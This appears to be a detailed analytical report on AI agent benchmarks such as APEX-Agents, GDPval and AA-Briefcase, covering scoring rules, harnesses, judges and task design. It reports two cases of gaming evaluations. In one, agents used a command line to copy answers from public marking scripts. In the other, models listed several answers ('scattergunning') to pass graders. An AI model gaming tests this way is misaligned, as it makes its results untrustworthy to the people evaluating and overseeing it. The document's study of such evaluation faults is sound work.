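Gemini 3 Flash used about five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 for a similar Pass@1, and more than 11 times as many as Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all of them were text that the harness sent to the model, because each new step includes the history of the run so far. Gemini 3 Flash took more steps than Claude Opus 4.5 and received nearly 100,000 tokens per step, compared with about 24,000. Every agent's final answers were short, averaging between 166 and 472 tokens.

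## The same models on different tests: how much of the drop comes from scoring

Mercor ran GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 on both APEX-v1-extended and APEX-Agents. Their mean scores on APEX-v1-extended were 63% to 67%, and their Pass@1 scores on APEX-Agents were 15% to 18%. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, because Pass@1 gives no partial credit. The rest comes from other differences between the tests, which the table shows alongside GDPval.

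| | APEX-v1-extended | GDPval (public tasks) | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a professional | 2.7 hours | About 7 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Where the information is | In the prompt, as text from 3.70 files on average | In the prompt and 1.92 attached files on average | In a world with 166 files on average |
| Tools | None | Web search and code for OpenAI's models, the developers' own apps for the others | Nine applications with 63 tools, no web search |
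| Usual output | One written response | Files such as spreadsheets and slides | A short message |
| Criteria per task | 14.81 | None for the main measure | 4.06 |
| Main measure | Mean score | Win-or-tie rate | Pass@1 |
| Who or what marks the work | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human experts | Gemini 3 Flash |

APEX-Agents describes its tasks as long-horizon, but a professional would finish one sooner, on average, than a task from either of the other tests. The tasks are no more interactive either, since the agent gets a single prompt, as it does on GDPval. The lower scores therefore can't be explained by tasks that take people longer or by instructions that change partway through.

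An agent does more work between the request and the answer on APEX-Agents than on the index. On the index, GPT-5 read at most 100,000 tokens of supplied documents and wrote one response. On APEX-Agents, it took 34 steps per run, and the harness sent it 963,000 tokens, many of them repeated history. Small errors can add up over that many steps. If every step had to succeed and each did so 98% of the time, the run would succeed about half the time. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because real agents can notice and repair mistakes.

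Answers were shorter on APEX-Agents than on the first version of the index. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)*, by Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues (2025), reports that average responses on that first version ranged from 3,679 characters for GPT-4o to 29,914 for Qwen 3 235B. On APEX-Agents, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest average final answer, at 472 tokens, or roughly 1,900 characters.

### Splitting the drop

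The index includes medicine and APEX-Agents does not, so the comparison should use only the three jobs they share. GPT-5's mean index score for those jobs is (61.3 + 63.1 + 77.9) ÷ 3 = 67.4%. Leaving out medicine changes each of the four models' scores by at most one point.

Vidgen and colleagues published mean scores as well as Pass@1, which makes it possible to change the test first and the scoring rule afterwards. For GPT-5, the arithmetic is

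change of test, with partial credit on both: 67.4 − 32.9 = 34.5 points

change from mean score to Pass@1: 32.9 − 18.3 = 14.6 points

share of the drop that remains with partial credit on both: 34.5 ÷ 49.1 = 70%.

| Model | Index, mean score | APEX-Agents, mean score | APEX-Agents, Pass@1 | Points lost to the change of test | Points lost to the change of rule | Share due to the change of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
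| GPT-5 | 67.4% | 32.9% | 18.3% | 34.5 | 14.6 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.2% | 34.1% | 18.4% | 31.1 | 15.7 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.5% | 34.8% | 18.4% | 27.7 | 16.4 | 63% |
| Grok 4 | 63.2% | 30.3% | 15.2% | 32.9 | 15.1 | 69% |

The models' scores dropped by 47.0 points on average. With partial credit on both tests, the drop is 31.6 points, about two thirds as large. Sampling error is far too small to explain a drop of that size.

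In proportional terms, however, the change of test and the change of scoring lower the average score about equally. The average mean score roughly halves between the tests, from 64.6% to 33.0%, and switching to Pass@1 roughly halves it again, to 17.6%.

How the drop divides between scoring and test also depends on which is changed first. If GPT-5 had met every criterion on 20% of the index's tasks, changing the scoring rule first would account for 47.4 of the 49.1 points, and changing the test for the other 1.7. Mercor reports the index as a mean score, so the actual percentage is unknown, but anyone could estimate it by running GPT-5 on the 100 open tasks.

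Still, Pass@1 would be an odd measure for the index. Its rubrics can include items such as a word limit, and a lawyer might still use a memo that runs slightly over. Vidgen and colleagues intended every APEX-Agents criterion to be essential, so the all-or-nothing rule makes more sense there. Changing the test first is therefore more informative, but the "two thirds" figure depends on that order.

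### GDPval and APEX-Agents

This calculation cannot include GDPval's win-or-tie rate, but the gains from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 can still be compared across the two benchmarks. On GDPval, the win-or-tie rate rose by about 32 points, partly because there were more ties. On APEX-Agents, the mean score rose by 5.8 points and Pass@1 by 4.7.

Part of the reason may be that GDPval compares every model with the same expert work. When a model's work is nearly as good as the expert's, a modest improvement can turn many narrow losses into ties or wins. The same improvement may not raise an APEX-Agents score if the number in the answer is still wrong.

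The difference persisted in later models. *Apodex 1.1* (Apodex Team, 2026), a developer's report on its own system, gives Claude Opus 5 a win rate of 89.4% on GDPval and a score of 42.3% on APEX-Agents, apparently Pass@1. DeepSeek V4 Flash beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by about ten points on APEX-Agents but by only 1.5 on GDPval. Apodex ran these models on GDPval in its own harness, so those GDPval figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Even so, a model could usually match or beat a professional's deliverable on GDPval and still fail more than half of the tasks on APEX-Agents.

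### Why the scoring rule did not cost more

The all-or-nothing rule could have cost much more than 15 points. If an agent had the same independent chance p of meeting each criterion, it would complete a rubric of n criteria with probability p^n. For GPT-5, using the average rubric length,

0.329^4.06 ≈ 0.011.

The predicted Pass@1 is about 1%, but Mercor observed 18.3%. For the other three models, the predictions range from 0.8% to 1.4%.

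A little under half of the error comes from using an average length. The 92 tasks with one criterion have no partial credit to lose, another 79 have two criteria, and the remaining 309 have about 5.5 on average. Applying the formula to each group gives

Pass@1 = (92 × 0.329 + 79 × 0.329² + 309 × r) ÷ 480,

where r is the average chance of completing one of the longer rubrics. It must be between 0.2% and 2.3%, depending on how the lengths of those rubrics vary between three and ten. The predicted Pass@1 is then 8% to 10%, still only about half of what GPT-5 achieved.

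The remaining error shows that GPT-5's successes were concentrated on certain tasks, partly because some tasks are much easier than others. If GPT-5 had an 18.3% chance of passing any task on each attempt, it would have passed about 80% of tasks at least once in eight attempts and almost none all eight times. It actually passed 31.0% at least once and 7.7% all eight times.

Criteria within a task are also related. In the car tariff case, for example, an agent that understands why the statute does not authorise the tariff will probably also predict the right winner. An agent that opens the wrong version of a valuation model may get every figure wrong. If the criteria were independent, between 57% and 64% of GPT-5's runs would have earned partial credit. Only 33.7% did, and the other runs succeeded or failed completely.

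This bunching made the drop from the scoring rule smaller. If the criteria had been independent and the mean score the same, GPT-5 would have lost 23 to 25 points in the switch to Pass@1 instead of 14.6.

### Law and banking

In Mercor's November 2025 results for the index, all four models scored higher in law than in banking or consulting. On APEX-Agents, only Gemini 3 Pro scored higher in law than in banking.

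| Model | Law minus banking, index (mean score) | Law minus banking, APEX-Agents (Pass@1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +16.6 points | −12.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +5.5 points | +5.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +18.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Grok 4 | +10.6 points | −0.5 points |

GPT-5 had a Pass@1 of 15.3% in law and 27.3% in banking, a difference probably too large to be due to chance. The other three differences on APEX-Agents could easily be due to chance.

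Law tasks have more criteria than banking tasks, which Vidgen and colleagues attribute to more banking tasks requiring a single value. This makes law tasks harder to pass under Pass@1, so a lower score on law doesn't necessarily mean that agents find legal files harder to search than financial ones. The paper does not include mean scores for each job, which would show how much the number of criteria contributes to the gap.

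Later results for banking allow a rough estimate. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a paper about a system that coordinates several agents, lists both the mean score and Pass@1 for seven other models on the banking tasks in APEX-Agents 1.1. GLM-5.1, for example, had a mean score of 46.8% and a Pass@1 of 39.6%. The gap ranged from 4.4 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 8.1 for Muse Spark 1.2 and averaged 6.4, less than half the gap across all three jobs in January.

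If GPT-5 also lost 6.4 points to the scoring rule in banking, its mean score there was about 33.7%. Its mean score for all jobs was 32.9%, so law and consulting together must have averaged

(3 × 32.9 − 33.7) ÷ 2 = 32.5%.

On this estimate, most of GPT-5's advantage in banking disappears under partial credit. But its 16.6-point advantage in law on the index disappears too, so GPT-5 still lost more in law than in banking. The estimate is rough because it applies the gap for newer models on revised tasks to an older model on the original tasks.

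The larger fall in law has several possible causes. The legal tasks on APEX-Agents take professionals longer than the banking tasks. The index also gives credit for stating individual legal rules, some of which a model could know without reading the documents closely.

The order of the jobs by score changed again as models improved. In early September 2026, just before the revision, Mercor listed top scores on the original APEX-Agents tasks of 67.9% in law, 67.3% in consulting and 55.7% in banking. Mercor gave mean score as the leaderboard's main measure but did not specify which measure it used for each job's results. If they are mean scores, they support the idea that Pass@1 overstated models' performance in banking in January, although the top models had also changed by then.

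### Coarser criteria and a different judge

The two mean scores give partial credit slightly differently. In the Kenvue task about terminal value, the only criterion is the final figure. If the rubric had also given a mark for each of the two inputs, an agent that found both but entered one in the wrong cell would score 67% instead of zero. The index often gives such marks, as in the consulting task about demand for PET.

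Scoring may therefore account for some of the two thirds as well, though it is hard to say how much. When Mercor roughly halved the length of the index's rubrics, the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 moved in opposite directions, each by less than four points. Those shifts are small compared with a 32-point drop, but the shorter rubrics still gave credit for intermediate results, and the tasks and judges changed too.

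The choice of judge could account for a few more points of the drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only judge for the extended version of the index. On the first version, Fennelly and colleagues found that it gave scores 6.1 points higher on average than the other two judges. If its scores on the extended index are too high by the same amount, lowering every index score by 6.1 points reduces the share of the drop due to the change of test only from 67% to 62%. This adjustment may be too large, since the other two judges' scores could have been too low.

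### Tasks refined against particular models

The largest unknown is probably how much the task writers raised the difficulty by trying drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Fennelly and colleagues say that reviewers of the first index also looked for tasks that were challenging enough, but they do not describe writers testing tasks on particular models and revising them in response.

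This kind of selection can lower a score without any change in the work. Suppose GPT-5 could complete 50 of 100 ordinary tasks, and the writers threw out 25 of those 50. Its success rate would fall from 50% to 33%, or 25 of the remaining 75. Nobody outside Mercor knows how many drafts the writers changed or discarded for this reason.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the effects of such selection in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took four datasets of language questions, removed the questions that a chosen model found easy, and tested 18 models on the rest. They then repeated the process with different chosen models.

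Filtering with a stronger model generally left questions that were harder for every model. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none exceeded 45% after the researchers filtered it with the strongest model. The ranking became unstable, and a model usually fell several places when the researchers used it as the filter. Human annotators also agreed less on the remaining questions, so some may have been ambiguous or mislabelled rather than difficult.

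Mercor's experts wrote and revised tasks instead of filtering a finished set. Phang and colleagues also examined two datasets in which people wrote questions to defeat a particular model. Again, the questions were harder for all models, and there were signs that the targeted model lost more than the others. On two rounds of questions written against the model RoBERTa-Large, most models did no better than guessing, and RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse than guessing. Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion, because they had only two such datasets and two target models.

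Grok 4 was not among the models available to the writers, so it provides a limited check on whether APEX-Agents was especially hard for the models that were. With partial credit on both tests, its score fell 32.9 points, compared with an average of 31.1 for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. If the tasks had been much harder for those three in particular, Grok 4's score should have fallen less than theirs. But Grok 4 may have been worse at using tools, which would hide such an effect.

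The two leaders in January, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, were also outside the writers' pool. Mercor's index results from November 2025 include neither model, so they cannot show whether either one's score fell less than the other models' scores.

Grok 4's result is weak evidence of the general effect, because refining the tasks could have made them harder for every model. If GPT-5 solved a draft at once, the evidence it needed might have been in an obvious place. The writer could make the task harder by requiring a second file, which would add to both the search and the deliberate difficulty. It may not be meaningful to separate the two for a task like that.

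### What could separate the causes

Much of the drop most plausibly came from having to find evidence and carry out many dependent steps. The models could do similar professional work on the index when given the documents. But coarser criteria and deliberate refinement would also lower the mean score, and the published results do not show how much each contributed.

Scores from late 2026 do not resolve this. In November, Mercor reported that Gemini 4 Carbon had a mean score of 80.0% on the index and scored 84.2% on APEX-Agents 1.1. If the second figure is Pass@1, as in Mercor's announcement of the revised test, the model's mean score on that test must be at least 84.2%, and the drop has disappeared. Better models are surely part of the reason, but Bennett and colleagues say that clearer tasks also raised scores overall.

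A direct test would be to run one model twice on the same APEX-Agents tasks, once with the whole world and once with only the relevant files. If everything else stayed the same, including the tools and the rubric, the difference in scores would measure how much the model loses by having to find the evidence. A third run with those files in the prompt and no tools would come close to the conditions of the index.

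To isolate the effect of scoring, all the runs would have to come from the same study. Mak and colleagues also recorded both the share of criteria met and complete passes, but they warn that their scores are not directly comparable with Mercor's leaderboard. They used each model's default reasoning effort and an older set of application servers, while Mercor used maximum effort and the latest servers.

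## Experiments that change the instructions, tools or harness

Several studies have kept a benchmark's tasks the same and changed only the instructions, tools or harness. They show how much the same model's score can change as a result, but none of them measures how much having to search for files affects the score.

### Shorter requests on GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval requests to an average of 42% of their original length. The short versions left out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the deliverable. Human experts graded GPT-5's work as worse than with the full requests, largely because the model struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier set of tasks, so its win rates are not comparable with the 39% in the main results.

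The short requests make GDPval more like APEX-Agents, where the agent also has to find the evidence. GDPval tasks come with far fewer files, so the search was much easier, but GPT-5 still performed worse.

However, the shorter requests left out more than directions to the data. A model could find every figure and still lose on format because it didn't know the client wanted a two-page PDF. The shorter requests also increased the human experts' advantage, because the experts had written the tasks and knew the missing context. A second professional who saw only the short request might have done worse too. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to a weakness of the model.

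### More reasoning and more checking

Patwardhan and colleagues also ran o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and the results improved with more effort. Comparing two models therefore means little unless their settings match.

A better prompt helped as well. Many of GPT-5's losses came from obvious formatting errors, so OpenAI wrote instructions that would suit any office task. It told GPT-5 to avoid a special hyphen that some computers display badly and to keep cover messages short. GPT-5 also had to convert every document to images, look for text that was cut off or overlapping, fix any problems, and repeat all the checks after a fix.

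The share of agents that inspected their deliverables as images rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points.

It is unclear how much of that gain came from the prompt, because OpenAI also let the agent download web pages from its working environment and had GPT-5 make four versions of each deliverable and choose the best. The five-point gain is about equal to the share of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost over broken formatting, but nearly two thirds of its PowerPoint files still had serious errors, so some of the gain probably came from something other than better formatting.

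GPT-5 could inspect the slides it made, but usually didn't until instructed to. The same instruction would presumably help less on APEX-Agents, where tasks usually require little formatting.

### A command line instead of application tools

In the most thorough experiment on APEX-Agents itself, published in September 2026, Mak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on all 480 original tasks with five different sets of tools. They kept the task text, basic instructions and stopping rules the same.

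In the first version, the agent had only application tools, which were 20 functions for reading and editing documents, spreadsheets, mail and so on, and it called them individually. In the second, it had only a command line and wrote its own commands and short programs to work on the files directly. The third version provided both. In the fourth, the agent had a command line and could save scripts for later tasks. In the fifth, called programmatic tool calling, it could act only by writing programs, which could combine the application tools in loops.

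| Tools | Opus 4.8: Pass@1 | Mean score | Cost per task | GPT-5.5: Pass@1 | Mean score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application tools only | 24.2% | 41.1% | $0.73 | 23.3% | 39.8% | $0.52 |
| Command line only | 30.0% | 48.5% | $0.48 | 28.3% | 44.6% | $0.40 |
| Both | 29.8% | 47.2% | $0.60 | 29.6% | 45.5% | $0.42 |
| Command line and saved scripts | 28.3% | 46.9% | $0.50 | 29.2% | 45.9% | $0.44 |
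| Programs that call application tools | 22.3% | 40.1% | $0.61 | 20.6% | 37.8% | $0.48 |

Across both models, the mean score was 6.2 points higher with only a command line than with only application tools (95% interval 3.6 to 8.7). Of 960 pairs of runs, the command-line run scored higher in 220 and lower in 144, and the other 596 were ties.

Agents with only a command line were also cheaper to run, using about 46% fewer tokens because one short program could replace many separate calls. The cost per task passed (cost per task divided by Pass@1) fell from $3.02 to $1.60 for Opus 4.8 and from $2.23 to $1.41 for GPT-5.5.

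Agents with both kinds of tools and agents with only a command line differed in mean score by 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. The gain therefore came from having a command line, and removing the application tools had no detectable effect.

Mercor's harness is closest to the version with both, so its application tools probably didn't hold agents back much, contrary to what Brand and Burnham suspected. This isn't certain, because the two harnesses offered different application tools.

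Programmatic tool calling did no better than calling the application tools directly, although it also let the agent write code, possibly because models could not use familiar Python libraries directly in this version. Its tool calls also failed more often than those made through the command line (13.8% versus 8.9%).

The choice of tools mattered least in law, where all five versions scored about the same. This may be because legal tasks depend mainly on reading and interpreting documents, which even simple tools can open.

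### The same tools on a different benchmark

Mak and colleagues repeated the experiment on 174 of TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks. The figures below are the share of tasks each model fully completed.

| Model and tools | APEX-Agents | TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, application tools only | 24.2% | 24.1% |
| Opus 4.8, command line only | 30.0% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.5, application tools only | 23.3% | 25.3% |
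| GPT-5.5, command line only | 28.3% | 47.7% |

The two benchmarks look equally hard when agents use application tools, but TheAgentCompany looks far easier when they use a command line. Conclusions about which kind of office work agents do better could therefore differ considerably depending on which tools the agents were given.

Part of the difference may come from the quality of the tools. TheAgentCompany doesn't supply functions for language models, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60 themselves, and a better set might have narrowed the gap. TheAgentCompany also has many software tasks, and these gained the most from a command line.

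During development, some agents used the command line to copy answers from the marking scripts in TheAgentCompany's public code repository instead of doing the work. Others used it to read the files that describe the simulated colleagues instead of messaging them. Mak and colleagues blocked both shortcuts before the runs they reported. They also repaired faults in the simulated colleagues, such as missed messages, so the 50.6% is not directly comparable with the 30.3% that Xu and colleagues recorded for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

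In the study, a judge model also assigned each failed run to one category of failure. With all five sets of tools, agents failed on APEX-Agents mainly because they omitted requirements, misapplied professional rules or definitions, or got numbers or formats wrong. Guessed values and wrong retrievals were more typical of TheAgentCompany.

This is only weak evidence against the view that searching for files is the main difficulty of APEX-Agents, because a judge that must choose one category for each failure may miss its cause. If an agent reports a wrong number because it opened an outdated valuation model, for example, the judge may record only the wrong number. Still, at least 70% of runs failed whichever set of tools the agents had, so better tools solved only a small part of the problem.

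### Instructions drawn from earlier runs

In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes from previous work could help agents stop repeating mistakes. The notes took the form of "skills", documents of reusable advice that an agent can open when they seem relevant. GPT-5.4 wrote the skills after reading records of its own earlier runs, then attempted tasks that had not contributed to them. It tried each of the 480 tasks five times with each type of skill.

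Some skills were workflow plans that set out steps in order, while others described the field's main concepts and rules. The records came from successful runs only or from a mixture of successes and failures. In one version of the mixture, GPT-5.4 had no information about which runs had succeeded. Without skills, GPT-5.4 passed 26.6% of attempts. The table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

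| Records used | Workflow plan | Concepts and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | +1.1 (−0.3 to 2.5) | +1.6 (0.2 to 3.0) |
| Successes and failures, labelled | +0.4 (−1.0 to 1.8) | +1.5 (0.1 to 3.0) |
| Successes and failures, unlabelled | +0.4 (−0.8 to 1.6) | +0.9 (−0.6 to 2.4) |

Only two of the six intervals exclude zero, both narrowly, and the intervals are not corrected for multiple comparisons. If skills helped at all, the benefit was small, and much less than the five or six points of Pass@1 that a command line added in the study by Mak and colleagues.

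The same method worked somewhat better on ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of customer and employee support tasks, where the best workflow plans added 3.8 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that operational tasks like these benefit from explicit sequences of actions. A hotel handles many similar booking changes, but advice drawn from one company's valuation may not help much with the next company's contract.

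### Two benchmarks in one harness

Artificial Analysis runs both GDPval and APEX-Agents tasks with Stirrup, its own open-source harness. This removes one problem with OpenAI's original comparison, in which some models ran in their developers' apps. The two tests still use different tools and scoring, according to Artificial Analysis's methodology.

| | GDPval-AA v2.1 | APEX-Agents-AA |
|---|---|---|
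| Tasks | 220 | 452 |
| Runs per task | 1 | 3 |
| Maximum turns | 250 | 200 |
| Main tools | Command line, web search, web pages, image viewer | Mercor's workplace applications, which the agent adds as needed |
| What the judge sees | Two models' deliverables | One model's answer and file changes, with the rubric |
| Judge | One of three models, chosen for each comparison | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Measure | Elo rating | Pass@1 |

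Artificial Analysis leaves two of the banking worlds out of APEX-Agents-AA because they depend on external services, which removes 28 of the original 480 tasks. It uses the same judge model that Mercor used in January.

GDPval-AA differs more from the original GDPval. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compare two AI deliverables without knowing which model made each. No human professional's work is included, so a high rating shows that a model beats other models, not that it matches an expert.

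The ratings also allow for mistakes by the judges. Artificial Analysis uses a method called Crowd-BT. In its standard form, if a model would win with probability p under perfect judging and the judge reports the right winner with probability q, the chance that the judge chooses that model is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

Under the usual Elo formula, a 400-point lead implies a win rate of about 91%. If the judge were right 90% of the time, the leading model would win only about 83% of the actual comparisons. Applying the usual formula to version 2.1 therefore overstates how often these judges prefer the higher-rated model's work.

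### Different leaders on the two lists

APEX-Agents-AA and GDPval-AA ranked Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 in opposite orders when Google released the Gemini model in May 2026. According to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Gemini 3.5 Flash came first on APEX-Agents-AA with a Pass@1 of 47.1%, compared with 37.7% for GPT-5.5. On GDPval-AA, GPT-5.5 led by 1,769 to 1,656. Under the ordinary Elo formula, that 113-point lead means GPT-5.5 would win about 66% of comparisons between the two.

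The older Gemini 3 Flash shows a similar pattern. It led Mercor's original APEX-Agents ranking in January, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives it a GDPval-AA rating of 1,204, below Gemini 3.1 Pro (1,314) and GPT-5.4 (1,674).

The type of output seems to explain the lead of more than nine points better than bias in Gemini 3 Flash, the judge on APEX-Agents-AA. The output is usually a short message on one test and a finished file on the other, and a model could be very good at finding and calculating figures but less good at presenting them. Mercor's check of the judge found very few wrong passes, and a bias large enough to create that lead would probably have been visible.

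Running the same tasks in another harness changed Gemini 3.5 Flash's score only slightly. Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards* reports a Pass@1 of 49.6%, 2.5 points above the result from Artificial Analysis.

GPT-5.5's scores varied more. It passed 37.7% of attempts for Artificial Analysis, but no more than 29.6% for Mak and colleagues with any set of tools. The 28 missing tasks cannot account for this. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all of them in the study by Mak and colleagues, its Pass@1 on the other 452 would be

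0.296 × 480 ÷ 452 = 31.4%.

That leaves a gap of about six points. Mak and colleagues used the default reasoning effort, while Artificial Analysis may have used a higher setting for GPT-5.5. That explanation would fit OpenAI's findings on GDPval, though differences in the harness could also have contributed.

By November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Alibaba's Qwen4 Max first on APEX-Agents-AA, with a Pass@1 of 59.1%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was still second, six months after its release, and an earlier Qwen model was third with 42.4%. Artificial Analysis ranked Qwen4 Max seventh on GDPval-AA, where neither of the other two models was in the top 15.

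The APEX-Agents-AA list omits many leading models, including the Claude models that lead GDPval-AA, so it doesn't show that Qwen4 Max was the best agent available for this kind of work. Mercor gives Claude Opus 5.5, one of the missing models, a score of 73.5% on the revised benchmark. That figure isn't directly comparable with 59.1%, but a model that does this well would very likely rank above Gemini 3.5 Flash on the original tasks too. The list has always been short. In April 2026, it had 18 entries, compared with 339 for GDPval-AA, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko.

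### Correct facts and good presentation in one test

*AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, also scores both kinds of quality. Its 91 tasks come from four simulated projects, in data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for a heavy-industry company. Each project lasts several weeks, and together they have thousands of source files. Agents must submit spreadsheets, presentations, memos and similar deliverables.

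A rubric checks whether a deliverable follows the instructions, uses the right evidence and reaches the right conclusions. Some of its requirements appear only in the source files, not in the request. Judges then compare the deliverable with another model's, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. Artificial Analysis combines the three results into a single Elo rating by treating the rubric scores as head-to-head matches.

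AA-Briefcase's separate scores for rubrics, analysis and presentation help explain an odd result from September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on AA-Briefcase but about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA. On AA-Briefcase, Astra's rubric scores and analysis improved while its presentation got worse. If GDPval-AA's judges give presentation a lot of weight, a model could easily become more accurate and still score lower there.

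GPT-6 Astra also took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, so it may have spent less time checking and improving its files. This is plausible because GPT-5's win rate rose in an earlier OpenAI experiment when its instructions required more checking. But Artificial Analysis did not test whether extra turns would have restored GPT-6 Astra's rating.

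AA-Briefcase also distinguished more clearly between the models at the top of GDPval-AA in November. The table gives each model's rating at its highest reasoning setting, where it has one. The two columns use different scales.

| Model | GDPval-AA | AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,866 | 1,796 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 1,857 | 1,729 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 1,856 | 1,672 |
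| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,838 | 1,811 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,830 | 1,781 |
| Qwen4 Max | 1,809 | 1,685 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 10 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA, well within the margin of error, but 124 points behind on AA-Briefcase. AA-Briefcase's larger collections of files and hidden requirements may explain the wider gap, although the two tests also cover different kinds of work.

AA-Briefcase runs each task in its long projects separately, and the agent does not see what it submitted earlier. Later tasks may instead include standard versions of the previous work, identical for every model. This prevents an early mistake from affecting the results of the whole project, but the benchmark therefore does not test whether an agent can keep a project going for weeks, or notice and correct its own error from the week before.

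## Audits of the tasks and the marking: hedged answers and APEX-Agents 1.1

In early July 2026, Mercor discovered that some models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. Better tools and instructions could not correct this fault in the marking. Bennett and colleagues call the practice scattergunning, but only when the project's files and messages settle which answer is right. Mercor removed or withheld those models' scores while it revised the benchmark, then released APEX-Agents 1.1 in September.

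### How a second answer earned credit

In an invented example, an agent has to value a company with an EBITDA of $40 million. Five similar companies are worth 8, 9, 10, 11 and 17 times their EBITDA. The company is therefore worth $400 million using the median multiple of 10, or $440 million using the mean of 11. A partner has told the team by email to use the median, and the task's only criterion is that the answer states a value of $400 million.

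An agent that never opens the email and picks one of the two figures at random will pass half the time. If it reports both, $400 million using the median and $440 million using the mean, it will pass every time, because the criterion checks only whether the right figure is present.

The advantage of hedging grows with the number of choices the agent leaves open. If the agent also doesn't know whether to use last year's earnings or next year's forecast, there are four possible values. A random guess is then right 25% of the time, while a list of all four is still certain to pass. Listing k answers makes Pass@1 behave rather like Pass@k, and the banker still has to work out which answer to use.

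Mercor's January check of the judge could not have revealed this, because the judge and the human experts both graded outputs against each criterion as written. A human grader would also have to accept that an answer with both figures states a value of $400 million.

### When two answers are better than one

Without the partner's email, either figure would be defensible. Since the agent isn't allowed to ask which one the partner wants, the most honest reply would be to give both and explain the difference.

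Bennett and colleagues accept that hedging is arguably correct when information is missing, but they say it is often a poor choice in professional work, where a banker normally picks the mean or the median and submits one model. They also acknowledge that some of the original tasks should have been more specific. Some of the hedging Mercor found may therefore have been a sensible response to a vague task, and some may have hidden the fact that the agent had not looked hard enough. The original scores do not separate the two cases.

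Requiring a single answer makes more sense for valuations than for predictions about pending court cases. Penalizing hedged predictions could train a model to sound more certain than it should.

### Clearer tasks and repaired tools

Mercor kept 80 tasks for each job, half the original number, and had experts audit them three times. In the first two audits, the experts checked that each task had one correct and well-specified answer. In the third, they checked that the project files gave agents a fair chance of finding the facts needed to answer the task.

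Mercor put most of these clarifying facts in emails, spreadsheets and documentation rather than in the request itself, because professionals rarely spell out every convention when they assign work. The new instructions tell agents that the files and messages may contain such information. They also define scattergunning and warn that hedged answers will receive no credit.

The dataset's description, Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, shows that the test has otherwise kept much the same shape.

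| | APEX-Agents | APEX-Agents 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 480 | 240 |
| Worlds | 33 | 31 |
| Average files per world | 166 | 167 |
| Average criteria per task | 4.06 | 3.98 |
| Tasks that require a file | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash with new instructions |
| Several answers where one is correct | Credit if the correct one is included | No credit for that criterion |

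Both missing worlds are from banking. They are probably the two that had extra applications for financial data, since all the remaining worlds have the same nine applications. The rubrics are almost as long as before, so their length cannot explain higher scores on the new version.

Mercor also repaired the tools. It searched 26,302 runs for software packages agents had tried to use, and installed any that appeared at least 25 times. A week before the revision, Mercor described other faults it had found while training open models on similar tasks. The PowerPoint tool returned nothing even when it had worked, and the PDF reader scrambled tables with several columns. Fixing the harness raised the average score of a small Qwen model from 22.74% to 28.69% before any training.

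One of these faults affected the marking. Models had much more trouble learning from tasks Mercor marked by comparing files before and after a run than from tasks it marked on the final message. The problem went away when Mercor switched to a tool that extracted the files' contents more accurately. If the January leaderboard relied on the older method, marking errors may explain part of the leading agents' five- to seven-point gap between file tasks and message tasks.

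### A judge that rejects hedged answers

Mercor chose DeepSeek V4 Flash as the new judge and improved its instructions with GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that do best on labelled examples. Mercor's researchers labelled 1,407 criteria from 337 runs by hand and set aside 354 of those criteria to test the judge. On this test set, Bennett and colleagues report a "massively improved detection rate" for scattergunning compared with a judge with no special instructions.

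The new judge was also more accurate than the average of three independent human graders. The comparison gave the judge an advantage, because the correct labels came from Mercor's own researchers, and it had learned from more than a thousand examples how those researchers distinguished a hedge from a passing note. The graders disagreed partly because the two can look similar. An answer of "$400 million (the mean would give $440 million)" could reasonably count as either.

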